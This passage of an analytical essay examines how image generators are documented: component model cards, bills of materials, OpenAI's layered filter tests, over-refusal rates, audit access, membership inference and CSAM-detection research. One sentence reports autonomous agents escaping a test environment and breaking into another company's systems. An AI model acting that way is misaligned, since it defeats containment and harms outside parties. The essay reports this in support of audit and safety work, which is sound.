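| Version and hash | Version only | Yes | Yes | No | Version only |
| Developer and licence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Parent model | Optional | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Training data | Short summary | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Measured error of data filters | No | No | No | No | No |
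| Intended and excluded uses | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Test prompts and settings | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Results by group | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Filter's policy text | No | No | No | No | No |
| Filter's threshold | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| How parts connect | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Removable parts | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Tests to repeat after a change | No | No | No | No | No |

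Three rows have no field in existing templates, so a component-level card would have to add them. Several templates have a general space for metrics, but none requires recall or false-positive rate. Hugging Face suggests questions about child safety, violence and non-consensual intimate images, but in an optional free-text section. A developer can skip that section and still have a complete card by the template's standard.

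### How a bill of materials records parentage

CycloneDX gives every part an entry with a type and a unique reference. According to erlef's *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.ModelCard*, the documentation for a software library that implements version 1.7, every "machine-learning-model" entry should have a model card, and no other type of entry may have one. The encoder, denoiser and filter in one generator can therefore each have a card in the same file. The format for these cards comes mainly from the TensorFlow Model Card Toolkit, which follows the 2018 proposal.

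Parentage goes in a part's "pedigree", which lists its ancestors and describes what changed. A separate list of dependencies records which parts the product needs. Here is a shortened record for Qwen-Image's text encoder, which is an unchanged copy of Qwen2.5-VL:

```json
{
  "components": [{
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "bom-ref": "qwen-image-text-encoder",
    "name": "Qwen-Image text encoder",
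    "pedigree": {
      "ancestors": [{
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "Qwen2.5-VL 7B"
      }],
      "notes": "Frozen: parameters unchanged"
    }
  }],
  "dependencies": [{
    "ref": "qwen-image",
    "dependsOn": ["qwen-image-text-encoder"]
  }]
}
```

Listing ancestors and dependencies separately is useful when someone finds a fault in a component such as Qwen2.5-VL. The ancestor lists show which models may have inherited the fault, and the dependency lists show which products contain those models.

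SPDX 3.0, which the Linux Foundation maintains, records these links as relationships between entries. A model can be a "descendant of" another model, and "trained on" or "tested on" a dataset. The AI profile has fields for a model's limitations, metrics, decision thresholds and safety risk assessment. The dataset profile covers size, collection process, preprocessing, known bias and sensitive personal information. If developers of image generators had published such records in 2023, a program could have found every model with a declared connection to LAION-5B within minutes of Thiel's report.

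A bill of materials contains only what somebody declared, and most of the thousands of models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5 came from people with little reason to write one. Neither format has a standard relationship specifically for a model that captioned or filtered another model's training data, so the writer has to use a more general link or free text.

### The card filled in for Qwen-Image

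Qwen-Image is a good worked example because its developers published more about it than many do, and its text encoder also exists as a separate model. Alibaba released the generator on 4 August 2025. The entries below come from the official model card, the developers' technical report, the file repository and other companies' documentation. "BLANK" means Qwen-Image's public documents don't give the information.

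| Field | Text encoder | Denoiser | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | Diffusion transformer, 20 billion | 54 million parameters to compress, 73 million to expand |
| Hash on the card | BLANK | BLANK | BLANK |
| Developer and licence | Qwen team, Alibaba; Apache 2.0 | Same | Same |
| Parent and changes | Qwen2.5-VL, frozen | None named | Autoencoder from Alibaba's Wan 2.1 video model; compressing half frozen, expanding half trained further |
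| Data sources and size | BLANK; left to Qwen2.5-VL's own report | Billions of captioned images; named sources BLANK | In-house collection of text-heavy images; size BLANK |
| Collection dates | BLANK | BLANK | BLANK |
| Data filters' measured error | BLANK | BLANK | BLANK |
| Intended uses | Reading prompts and input images | Generating and editing images | Compressing and rebuilding images |
| Excluded uses | BLANK | BLANK | BLANK |
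| Capability tests | Left to Qwen2.5-VL's own report | Public tests of image quality, prompt-following and text in images | Reconstruction quality |
| Safety tests and known failures | BLANK | BLANK | BLANK |

NVIDIA, which redistributes the same model, breaks it down by component in its card and gives the sizes. The developer's official card (Qwen, 2025) opens with an introduction, news and a quick-start guide, and is less clear about the components in this respect.

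All the classifier fields are empty because the Qwen-Image pipeline has no safety filter. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* lists five parts for the pipeline: a scheduler (which sets the denoising steps), an autoencoder, a text encoder, a tokenizer (which splits the prompt into units), and the transformer. Alibaba may run filters on its own hosted service, but a deployer who downloads the model has to supply one. The card should state in the field for removable parts that the release has no filter, since otherwise a reader can't tell whether the filter is absent or just undocumented.

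Outsiders can work out some of the details a card omits. Qwen's repository keeps the text encoder, transformer and autoencoder in separate folders, and Hugging Face displays a hash for each large file. Anyone can compare the encoder's hashes with those in Qwen2.5-VL's own repository, and a match confirms that the developers left the encoder unchanged. The repository's commit identifier, which marks its state at a given moment, is a poor substitute because it changes even when only the card's text is updated, as happened with 75e0b4b, the newest commit in one listing. Qwen's editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, has its own copy of an encoder, so a full bill of materials would need an entry for that as well.

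Outsiders cannot recover the collection dates or the error of the data filters. The technical report describes filtering in several stages, including a filter for sexual and violent content, but does not give that filter's recall. A blank does not prove that the developers failed to do something, since they may have run safety tests and kept the results private. Either way, a deployer would have to run its own end-to-end test to estimate how often the product makes an unsafe image.

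A list of the components that run during generation would miss that the encoder was also used to prepare the training data. In *Qwen-Image*, Willison (2025) quotes the developers as saying that they used a captioning model, "e.g., Qwen2.5-VL", to describe training images. The model that encodes the user's prompt was therefore also used to caption the denoiser's training images, much as CLIP had several uses in Stable Diffusion. A card could warn reviewers in one line that if Qwen2.5-VL tends to leave something out of its descriptions, the captions and the encoder may share the gap.

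Much of this card was out of date within 14 months. A deployer who upgraded to the current downloadable successor, Qwen-Image-2.1, but kept the old card would have incorrect information about the denoiser, text encoder and licence. The new denoiser has 7 billion parameters, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026), roughly a third as many as the original. Unsloth AI lists the text encoder as Qwen3-VL. Developpez.com's *Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1, un modèle IA de génération d'images* notes that Apache 2.0 no longer applies, and Qwen's page for the fast version, Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, lists a "qwen-research" licence instead.

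### What automatic card writers can fill in

Filling in a dozen fields for each of several components is tedious, and language models could do some of the work. To test this, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer built MCGenie, described in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026). They chose 48 models with long, popular cards on Hugging Face, removed the cards, and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining text files and any associated paper. They told it to cite a source for everything and to write "Insufficient information" where it found nothing.

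A panel of language models checked the results and found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards. The other 22 had an average of 1.4 faulty subsections out of 34. Most errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size, and about 23% were unsupported guesses. These figures may be too favourable, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the two main judges and was partly evaluating its own output, and nobody checked the verdicts by hand.

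The blanks are more informative for a component-level card.

| Subsection | Empty in the human-written cards (of 48) | Empty in MCGenie's cards (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Training datasets | 3 | 17 |
| Licence | 14 | 25 |
| Excluded uses | 19 | 16 |
| Decision thresholds | 45 | 33 |
| Results for combined groups | 44 | 41 |

MCGenie often failed to name the training data even when the original card had done so. It also had trouble with licences, probably because Toma and colleagues removed the file where developers on Hugging Face usually state them. It reported more thresholds than the human authors, but many of the models are language models that may not have a threshold to report. The model's paper was its most important source. When the team withheld the papers for the 26 models that had one, MCGenie couldn't name the training datasets for 17 of them and found no results for combined groups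 for any of the 26.

A companion tool, MCTidy, only had to move existing text into a standard template, but it still made mistakes. In ten cards, it copied the template's instructions for the ethics section as if they were content. For DeepSeek-V2-Chat, it added broad claims about safety practices that the developers had never made. A blank entry would be better for a reviewer, because an invented safety claim looks the same as a real one.

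*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, covering 2,541 models and datasets. Language models first wrote reference cards from each project's paper, code repository and Hugging Face page. The models under test then tried to reproduce the cards from the paper alone. The best model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, was almost always faithful to its source but left out about 21% of the fields in model cards and 30% in dataset cards. On average, the tested models filled in more than 70% of the fields on model details and performance, but less than half of those on ethics and maintenance.

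Giving the best model all three sources barely improved its scores, so missing sources don't seem to be the main cause of the omissions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model struggled to find facts scattered through long documents. Newer models are much better at this, so the omission rate is probably lower now. The test also doesn't measure the omission of facts that no document contains, because the reference cards came from the same documents. If nobody published a data filter's error rate, for example, it would be missing from both cards and the tool's score wouldn't drop.

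A good tool could therefore fill in the hashes, licences, declared parents and connections between parts, since it can read or compute these from the files. If the model is downloadable, the tool could also run the safety tests and report the results as new evidence. The developer has to supply the collection dates, the labellers' instructions and the error of the original data filters, and may no longer know them if nobody wrote them down at the time.

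## The case for documenting the whole system

People who prefer system cards focus on what users see. A hosted service may rewrite a prompt, refuse it, or block the finished picture, so testing the generator alone may not show how the product behaves. A generator that readily draws politicians may do little harm if a language model first removes their names from every prompt.

OpenAI has documented its image products as whole systems since 2022, and its card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 contains enough numbers to check the argument for doing so.

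### OpenAI's earlier system cards

The DALL·E 2 card covered the product's risks and safeguards during a preview for a limited number of users, along with how OpenAI had filtered the training data. About a month into the preview, users had made more than 3 million images and the company had already revised one of those safeguards, its text filters, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022).

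DALL·E 3 followed in October 2023 as part of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists five safeguards around the generator: refusals by ChatGPT, classifiers that checked the conversation, blocklists of particular words, prompt rewriting by ChatGPT, and classifiers that checked the image. In a test prompt about Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii, ChatGPT replaced his name with "a political leader". An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew him anyway. A filter on the rewritten prompt would have found nothing wrong, so only a check on the image could have caught the problem.

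OpenAI then tested the launch version on 500 prompts from early users that were likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image component refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% still produced a picture of a public figure, and the rest produced pictures without one. Testing any one safeguard alone could not have shown that 0.7% rate.

The card also describes how OpenAI built its output filter for "racy" (sexual or suggestive) images, a small model on top of a frozen CLIP image network. The team first labelled the filter's training images by whether a text classifier had flagged the prompt. This worked badly because a flagged prompt could still produce a safe picture. They then cleaned up the labels, pasted small pieces of racy images into harmless ones as extra training examples, and ran the filter on three crops of each picture. The filter then caught 50 of 64 violating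 images in a test set, up from 1, though many had only a small offensive area. Its false-positive rate on another test set fell from 22.3% to 10.4%.

Besides blocking pictures, this filter could help steer DALL·E 3 away from racy content. When it flagged a picture, the system could run the prompt again and use the filter's scores to guide the denoising. An end-to-end test captures the effect of this steering, but the filter's recall doesn't.

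In March 2025 OpenAI introduced image generation inside GPT-4o. The process is autoregressive, producing a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. Such a design may have no separate text encoder or denoiser to document, which favours system cards. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports how often the system avoided unsafe output and how often it complied with requests that its policies allow. OpenAI ran each test with only the filters on, then again with the chat model also able to refuse.

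| Test prompts | No unsafe output: filters only | With chat refusals | Allowed requests not refused: filters only | With chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From outside testers attacking the system | 95.5% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Synthetic conversations | 96.9% | 97.5% | 89.9% | 83.0% |
| Based on real-world scenarios | 92.9% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

On the outside testers' prompts, the chat model's refusals cut unsafe outputs from 4.5% to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose from 5.9% to 14.4%. For violent, abusive and hateful images, the system refused about a fifth of the allowed requests. The chat model's refusals added fairly little safety, probably because the filters would have stopped many of the same requests. A card for the chat model alone would not have shown this, because the added benefit depends on what the filters already block.

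Some of the scores rest on very few examples. The outside testers' set for illicit instructions had 25 examples, and OpenAI reports a score of 99.9%, which is impossible if each example was run only once. OpenAI may have run each example many times, but it doesn't say so in the card.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), for a video generator, gives its main safety score the same name as the GPT-4o score, "not_unsafe", but the two scores measure different things. In the GPT-4o tests, a harmless picture counted as a success even if no filter had intervened. For Sora 2, OpenAI generated videos with a "helpful-only" version of the model, which usually means one trained to comply with any request, and measured recall, the share of unsafe videos that the filters blocked. Recall ranged from 95.1% for violence and gore to 99.7% for self-harm, the category in which the filters also blocked the largest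 share of harmless videos (5.4%). Scores of about 96% in both cards therefore don't show that the two products are equally safe.

The Sora 2 figures come from testing one component on videos from a model that users never get. They are less informative about the product than an end-to-end test would be, though they may remain more accurate after OpenAI retrains the generator.

### The test of ChatGPT Images 2.0

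The main new concern in OpenAI's five-page *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (21 April 2026) is that the model's realism could make deepfakes of real people and events more convincing. Most of the card covers the filters, which are text classifiers that check the request and a "safety reasoning model" that checks the generator's inputs and the finished picture.

OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts intended to produce violating images across all its policy categories. It let the generator make the images even where a filter would have stopped it, then used its automated grader to identify the ones that broke the policy. OpenAI then worked out which of those each layer of filters would have caught. It repeated the test for thinking mode, which adds reasoning and web search. That mode produced so few violating images on the first run that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more.

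| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by both layers | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by the image layer only | 129 | 184 |
| Caught by the prompt layer only | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Combined recall | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Safe outputs | 99.1% | 99.2% |

OpenAI gives the total for each layer, and the rows for "both layers" and "image layer only" follow by subtraction. In instant mode, the image layer caught 598 violating images and the prompt layer caught 529, which adds up to 1,127. Together the layers caught only 658 different images, so 469 must have set off both layers.

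A reviewer will want to know whether the two layers tend to miss the same images. If their errors were independent, the expected number that both miss would be

$$V(1-r_I)(1-r_P) = 685 \times \frac{87}{685} \times \frac{156}{685} \approx 20$$

where $V$ is the number of violating images, and $r_I$ and $r_P$ are the recall of the image layer and the prompt layer. The actual number was 27. The prompt layer caught 77% of all violating images, but only 69% of the ones that the image layer had missed.

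So the layers' errors overlap slightly. If the layers were independent, a gap this large would still occur by chance about one time in twenty. In the worst case, where the prompt layer caught nothing new, 87 images would have got through. In thinking mode, independent layers would have missed about 56 images and the actual layers missed 58, which is close to no overlap. The cards for Stable Diffusion v1 had no figures like these.

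The grader is a weak point in this calculation. If it misses some of the same violating images as the filters, those images are never counted. In instant mode, it rated 2,427 images acceptable. If 1% of those broke the policy and the filters missed them too, the number of unsafe images shown would rise from 27 to about 51. The card has no comparison between the grader and human judges.

### Why recall fell and the safe share did not

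Almost the same share of prompts ends safely in instant mode and thinking mode, although the filters' recall is much lower in thinking mode, where they miss one violating image in eight instead of one in 25. As before, the rate of unsafe images shown is the share of images that violate the policy multiplied by the share of those that the filters miss. This is 22.0% × 3.9%, or 0.87%, for instant mode and 6.7% × 12.5%, or 0.84%, for thinking mode. Thinking mode makes about a third as many violating images, but the filters miss about three times as large a share of them, so the two changes nearly cancel out. The remaining difference is not meaningful, since it rests on only 27 and 58 missed images.

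OpenAI attributes the drop in violating images to training the thinking model to turn bad requests into safe pictures. OpenAI doesn't directly explain why recall fell, but the model probably turns the most obvious requests into something harmless, and those are also the easiest for a filter to catch. That leaves a higher proportion of requests that look innocent. This would hurt the prompt layer's recall most, and it did fall furthest, from 77.2% to 47.8%, while the image layer's fell from 87.3% to 76.9%.

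This strongly supports testing the parts together. Suppose a reviewer had one card for the filters, tested on instant-mode pictures, and another for the thinking-mode generator. Multiplying the generator's 6.7% by the filters' 3.9% miss rate would give 0.26%. The true figure is more than three times higher, even though both cards would be accurate.

A reader needs both the recall and the share of safe outputs, because either can mislead on its own. The safe share depends heavily on the choice of test prompts. If OpenAI had replaced half of its prompts with requests for fishing boats, the share of unsafe images shown would have halved without any improvement in the product. Recall wouldn't have changed, since it counts only the violating images. But recall alone would make thinking mode look worse, even though the generator had become safer. Recall also matters more if someone finds a way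 around the generator's training, because the filters would then be the only remaining safeguard.

Neither figure measures how often ordinary users see unsafe images, and OpenAI cautions that its test prompts don't represent normal traffic. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people make 4 billion images a week with the company's products. If one request in 10,000 were like the test prompts (an invented share), a 0.87% failure rate would mean about 3,500 unsafe images a week. If the share were one in a million, it would mean about 35. The card doesn't estimate this share, though it affects the total far more than a few points of recall would.

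### What the card leaves out

The Images 2.0 card has no section on training data or architecture, so readers can't tell what OpenAI trained the generator on, whether there is a separate text encoder, or whether the model that checks the pictures and the model that makes them were developed from the same model. OpenAI added a paragraph on data to the Images 2.5 card, but most of its wording also appears in the card for Sora 2, a video generator, so readers can learn little from it about either system.

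The Images 2.0 card also has no figure for wrongly blocked requests, although the GPT-4o and Sora 2 cards do. Under its definitions, a service that blocked every request would score 100% for both combined recall and safe outputs. OpenAI had already generated the 2,427 acceptable images, so it could have reported how many of them its filters would have blocked.

The card also doesn't split the results by type of harm. OpenAI did this in September, when it tested Images 2.0 again as a baseline for Images 2.5, and the differences were large. Hate prompts led to a safe picture 82.7% of the time. Sexual prompts did so only 10.4% of the time, and the service blocked 87.6% of them. Protection against sexual images therefore depended almost entirely on blocking, which can't be seen from the overall average. Some categories were also very small. The percentages for extremism are consistent with a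 set of only 39 prompts. If so, the 0% unsafe result for Images 2.5 is compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

The omission hardest to defend is the recall and precision of the monitor that checks Images 2.0 for dangerous biological content. OpenAI asked the model for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make biotoxins and other dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert found a few of them accurate enough to be potentially helpful. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards it uses for models with high biological capability, and had its safety reasoning model check every input and output against a special policy. It tested this monitor on 772 images and called its recall and precision "comparable" to those of its text systems, but gave no number for either.

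With 772 violating images, OpenAI could have measured a recall of 90% to within about two percentage points. Measuring precision requires some harmless images in the test set, but the card describes all 772 as falling into the risk category, so it is also unclear how OpenAI measured precision. The September card repeats the word "comparable" and no longer gives the number of images.

A defender of these cards could reply that most of the missing information wouldn't change a reviewer's decision. OpenAI runs the whole service, so outsiders can't swap its text encoder or switch off its filters, and they couldn't act on a list of parts. An end-to-end test should detect bad pictures whether they come from bad training data or something else. Whether the layers share a parent model also matters less when a test directly measures how often they fail together. Mitchell and colleagues accepted from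 the start that a card need not reveal proprietary techniques.

This is a good answer on architecture, at least for a hosted service, but it is weaker on data. An end-to-end test finds only problems that its prompts trigger, and no number of prompts would have uncovered the abuse images that Thiel found in LAION-5B. Those images were illegal pictures of real children, and their circulation did harm whether or not Stable Diffusion ever produced anything similar. The answer also doesn't address the biology monitor, whose recall is the kind of system-level result that these cards are meant to report.

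### When a part changes

An end-to-end result applies to one combination of generator, filters and settings, and it lapses when any of them changes. OpenAI acknowledged this when it called the GPT-4o card a "snapshot of our safety approach at launch". Images 2.5 came out 20 weeks after Images 2.0, and Images 2.6 followed eight weeks later. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a new system card for Images 2.6, but anyone who relies on these results has to keep checking for newer results.

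Even the figures for a single version can change between tests. In April's test, 0.87% of the prompts for Images 2.0 in instant mode led to an unsafe picture that the user would have seen. In September's, 1.64% did. OpenAI doesn't say whether it changed the prompts, the grader or the filters between the tests, and any of these could explain the difference. Images 2.5 scored 1.09% in the September test, but OpenAI notes that the improvement over Images 2.0 was not statistically significant. The improvement was also smaller than the unexplained gap between the two results for Images 2.0.

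The same model can also run behind different filters at the same time. Testers used DALL·E 3 both in ChatGPT and through the API, the interface for outside developers, and OpenAI warned that the safeguards and results could differ between them. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that the API kept blocking requests that ChatGPT accepted, even at the "low" moderation setting. The output check rejected one of these requests, for a surreal aerobics show with goth presenters, as sexual. This is only one person's report, but OpenAI itself says that it can remove its CSAM scanning for business customers who meet strict criteria. A card that describes "the system" may therefore not describe the version a given customer uses.

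The problem is much worse for open-weight models, because any user can delete the filters. OpenAI's counts for Images 2.0 give an idea of how much that could matter, although outsiders can't download that model. The table shows the share of test prompts that would produce an unsafe image with some of the filters off, assuming the generator stays the same.

| Filters running | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
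|---|---|---|
| Both layers | 0.87% | 0.84% |
| Image layer only | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Prompt layer only | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| None | 22.0% | 6.7% |

The two modes look equally safe with both layers on, but with both off, instant mode is more than three times as likely as the other mode to produce an unsafe picture. An end-to-end score for the full product would not show this difference. Someone deciding whether to release a generator's weights needs the bottom row, because some people will run the generator without either layer.

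Replacing a part is harder to plan for than removing one. The filters' combined recall differed by almost nine percentage points between two modes of the same product. A deployer who fine-tunes an open-weight generator, or uses the same filter with a different generator, could see a change at least as large. OpenAI now lists a separate model card for its CSAM image classifier next to its system cards, but the classifier's recall could differ on another generator's images.

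## The case that documents prove little without outside checks

Sceptics of documentation point out that the developer chooses the tests, the grader and the wording of a model card. They add that readers cannot tell from the card alone whether a claim such as "We removed known abuse images from the training data" is true.

How much an entry should change a reader's mind depends on who would write it. Let $T$ be the event that a claim is true and $E$ the event that the developer publishes it. Then

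$$\frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(\text{not } T \mid E)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid \text{not } T)}$$

A reader learns nothing from a developer's claim to have filtered its data if developers who skipped the filtering would make the same claim. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 80% of developers filter their data but all developers say they do. A reader who sees the claim should still be only 80% sure that it is true.

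Even a true entry may change nothing, because nobody has to act on it. Kale and colleagues argue that disclosing safeguards is "only effective if deployment is actually contingent on implementing them", and developers can still release models that have no safeguards against CSAM. The card for such a model could accurately state "no filter", and people could download it anyway. Audits have the same limit, because an auditor can establish that a card is accurate but somebody else has to reject the model.

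*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable systems, separates evaluation, in which auditors assess a system against a standard, from verification, in which they check the developer's claims. It recommends giving auditors secure access to non-public information for both. Without that access, an outsider can easily verify some of a model card's entries but can barely check others.

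### Files and named datasets

For an open-weight model, a component's identity is the easiest claim to check, because outsiders can compare hashes, as with Qwen-Image's text encoder. But a mismatch doesn't show how much the component has changed. Kale and colleagues point out a related weakness in hash lists of known abuse models, which an offender can evade by slightly modifying a model.

An outsider can then compare the parameters by subtracting one set from the other. A copy saved at lower precision differs only by small rounding errors, whereas further training usually leaves a pattern. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), Africa, Heine and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for such patterns in adapters, which are small add-on files that specialise a generator in a subject or style. They first collected the cards and metadata of 63,288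 adapters from a large hosting site. About 21% contained a detailed training record. Another 45% came from a tool that records little more than the base model, a step count and a trigger word. Uploaders control all of this information and can falsify it.

The team therefore calculated the main direction in which each adapter pushes the generator's internal signals. On adapters trained on faces, a simple classifier used this direction to tell child, youth and adult subjects apart with an AUROC of 0.993, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. The direction was almost useless for recovering training settings such as the learning rate, so it seems to reflect the subject. But the team trained all of these adapters themselves, on harmless images, and when they hid the subject behind a trigger word, they could recover it only partially.

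None of this works on a hosted generator, since outsiders have no files to compare. They can't confirm that the service runs the model its card describes.

Anyone can search a named dataset if it is public, as Thiel did with LAION-5B. The search shows what the dataset contains, but not whether the developer trained on it or also used other data. With a private dataset, an auditor would have to search it on the developer's terms and then trust that it was the one the developer used.

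### Testing whether an image was in the training data

Given a trained model and one item, a membership test predicts whether the item was in the training data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives a formal definition in which the tester may have extra knowledge, such as samples from the same source.

The simplest version for a diffusion model measures $\ell(x)$, the denoiser's average error in predicting the noise added to an image $x$, which is the error that training minimises. Models tend to do slightly better on images they trained on, so the tester guesses "member" if

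$$\ell(x) < \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. An obvious difficulty is that some images, such as a clear blue sky, are easy for any model. A low error may reflect an easy image instead of a familiar one.

Published results for these tests have looked better than they should. In *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, Liang and You (2024) tested the leading methods on a new benchmark with pre-trained models and less biased data, and the methods did significantly worse. If members and non-members come from different websites, for example, a test can score well by telling the websites apart. Liang and You concluded that the tests available then could not reliably identify unauthorised data in pre-trained diffusion models.

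A positive result is also open to challenge. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often flag images that closely resemble a training image but were not used in training. They imagine an auditor presenting a match in court and the company discrediting it by showing that the same test also matches similar images it never used.

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that such a test is convincing evidence only if its false-positive rate is known. This is the chance that the test would report a match if the model had never trained on the item. Measuring it would require versions of the model trained without the item, and retraining a large generator for each disputed item is far too expensive. Testing other items from outside the training data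 doesn't solve this, because they may differ from the disputed one in ways that affect the score.

Three methods may give sounder evidence that a model was trained on particular data. First, the data's owner can plant a distinctive item, called a "canary", before anyone collects the data. If the owner picks the canary at random from 1,000 similar candidates and keeps the other 999 private, a model that never saw it will rank it first only one time in 1,000, so the false-positive rate is known. Second, the owner can watermark the data. The third method is extraction, or getting the model to reproduce a training item.

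All three can prove that something was in the training data, but a card's safety claims are more often about what was left out, such as when a developer claims to have removed all sexual images. A failed extraction doesn't show that an image was absent. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) covers newer tests and cautions that a negative result from them doesn't show absence either.

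Testing many images doesn't help much. Suppose a test detects 5% of the images that were in the training data and wrongly flags 1% of those that weren't, and an auditor runs it on 10,000 suspect images. The auditor should expect 100 flags if the developer trained on none of them and 104 if it trained on 100 of them. The count would vary by about ten either way by chance, so the auditor couldn't tell the two cases apart.

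Testing for CSAM is harder still. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) notes that the most effective tests need training examples from the category in question, which auditors may not possess, and studies what is possible without examples. For now, the best evidence that a dataset was clean is probably a record of its cleaning, including the filter's logs, the fingerprint lists and the dates. Auditors can inspect that record only with the company's cooperation.

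### Repeating the filter tests

Filter results are easier to verify, at least for a filter that outsiders can download. An auditor needs images that the developer has never seen, because a developer who has the test images can train on them. The people who label the images also need the developer's policy text. Otherwise a disagreement about what counts as violent will look like a mistake by the filter.

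The auditor's test set doesn't have to be huge. Suppose a card reports a recall of 95% and the filter catches 17 of the auditor's 20 violating images. The card could still be right, because a filter with 95% recall would catch 17 or fewer about one time in 13. If the filter catches 170 out of 200, the card's figure is almost certainly wrong for images of that kind. The developer could reply that its own test images were different, but that is a fair defence only if the card describes them.

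An outsider can learn less about a hosted filter. Anyone with an account can send prompts and count the unsafe pictures that come back, which roughly repeats an end-to-end test. But they can't calculate recall, the share of unsafe cases the filter catches, because the service never shows the pictures it blocked. OpenAI could calculate recall for ChatGPT Images 2.0 only by letting the generator make images that the filters would have stopped.

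Such testing may also break the service's rules, because a useful test of a filter consists mainly of prompts that draw out undesirable material. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains that usage policies generally prohibit such prompts, and that violating the usage policy also violates the terms of service.

### How much access an auditor needs

Companies resist giving auditors more access because it could expose trade secrets and private data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much that access helps. They trained neural networks to act as auditors, and varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see.

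One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access to the model did. In another task, the developer sometimes passed off the model's response to a different input as the real one, and the auditor had to spot the substitution. Access was decisive in this task, and seeing the model's early layers helped most.

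An image service could cheat in a similar way by secretly sending an auditor's prompts to a stricter version of the generator. The experiments used small classifiers, so the exact trade-offs won't carry over to image generators. But they suggest that more queries can partly make up for limited access if the company answers honestly, and that an auditor who can't count on honest answers needs to see inside the model.

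Goyal and colleagues also describe a recent case in which OpenAI set the terms of an outside investigation. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address seven questions agreed in advance, but could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Although they were investigating an incident rather than auditing a card, an auditor checking a card's claims about private data or hosted filters would depend on the company in the same way.

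### Why ordinary testing stops at CSAM

A tester can check whether a generator makes violent pictures by asking it for some, but doing the same for CSAM is a crime in many countries. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* states that testing models with CSAM, even simulated CSAM, is illegal in the United States. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) says that even an unsuccessful attempt to generate it can be illegal. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes a similar ban in Britain, which has left most companies relying on "indirect and imperfect methods".

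Kale and colleagues describe what each party may legally do, mainly under US law. The hotlines are organisations such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

| | General public | AI developers and hosts | Reporting hotlines | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possess CSAM | No | Only in rare cases | Yes | Yes |
| Obtain fingerprints of known images | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
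| Train a model on CSAM | No | Only in rare cases | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM to test a model | No | No | No | Yes |

Only law enforcement can directly test whether a generator produces child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and Kale and colleagues note that it may lack the money or technical skill to do so. Developers either test harmless substitutes or skip this testing entirely. Classifiers that detect CSAM have no public benchmark, so outsiders can't compare developers' figures against a common test.

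In *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford, told Tech Policy Press that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders do not. She wants Congress to pass a narrow exemption for testing. Arkansas has one, but it doesn't protect testers from federal law. Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create a legal defence for testers they authorise.

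Suriyakumar and colleagues have also developed a way to test adapters without producing images. They feed random noise and no prompt into a generator with an adapter attached, record its internal activity, and stop before it renders. A classifier then predicts from the recordings whether the adapter was trained on CSAM. The team tested the method on real abuse adapters, which it accessed through authorised organisations without handling any abuse images.

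The method caught every abuse adapter for all three base models: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev. With so few examples, the true miss rates could be as high as about 15%, 8% and 4%, respectively. For FLUX.1-dev, it wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless adapters. Users of CivitAI, a popular hosting site, train hundreds of thousands of adapters in a month. At that error rate, a person would have to review about 4,200 false alarms for every 100,000 harmless adapters. Suriyakumar and colleagues don't claim that the method would be as accurate in deployment.

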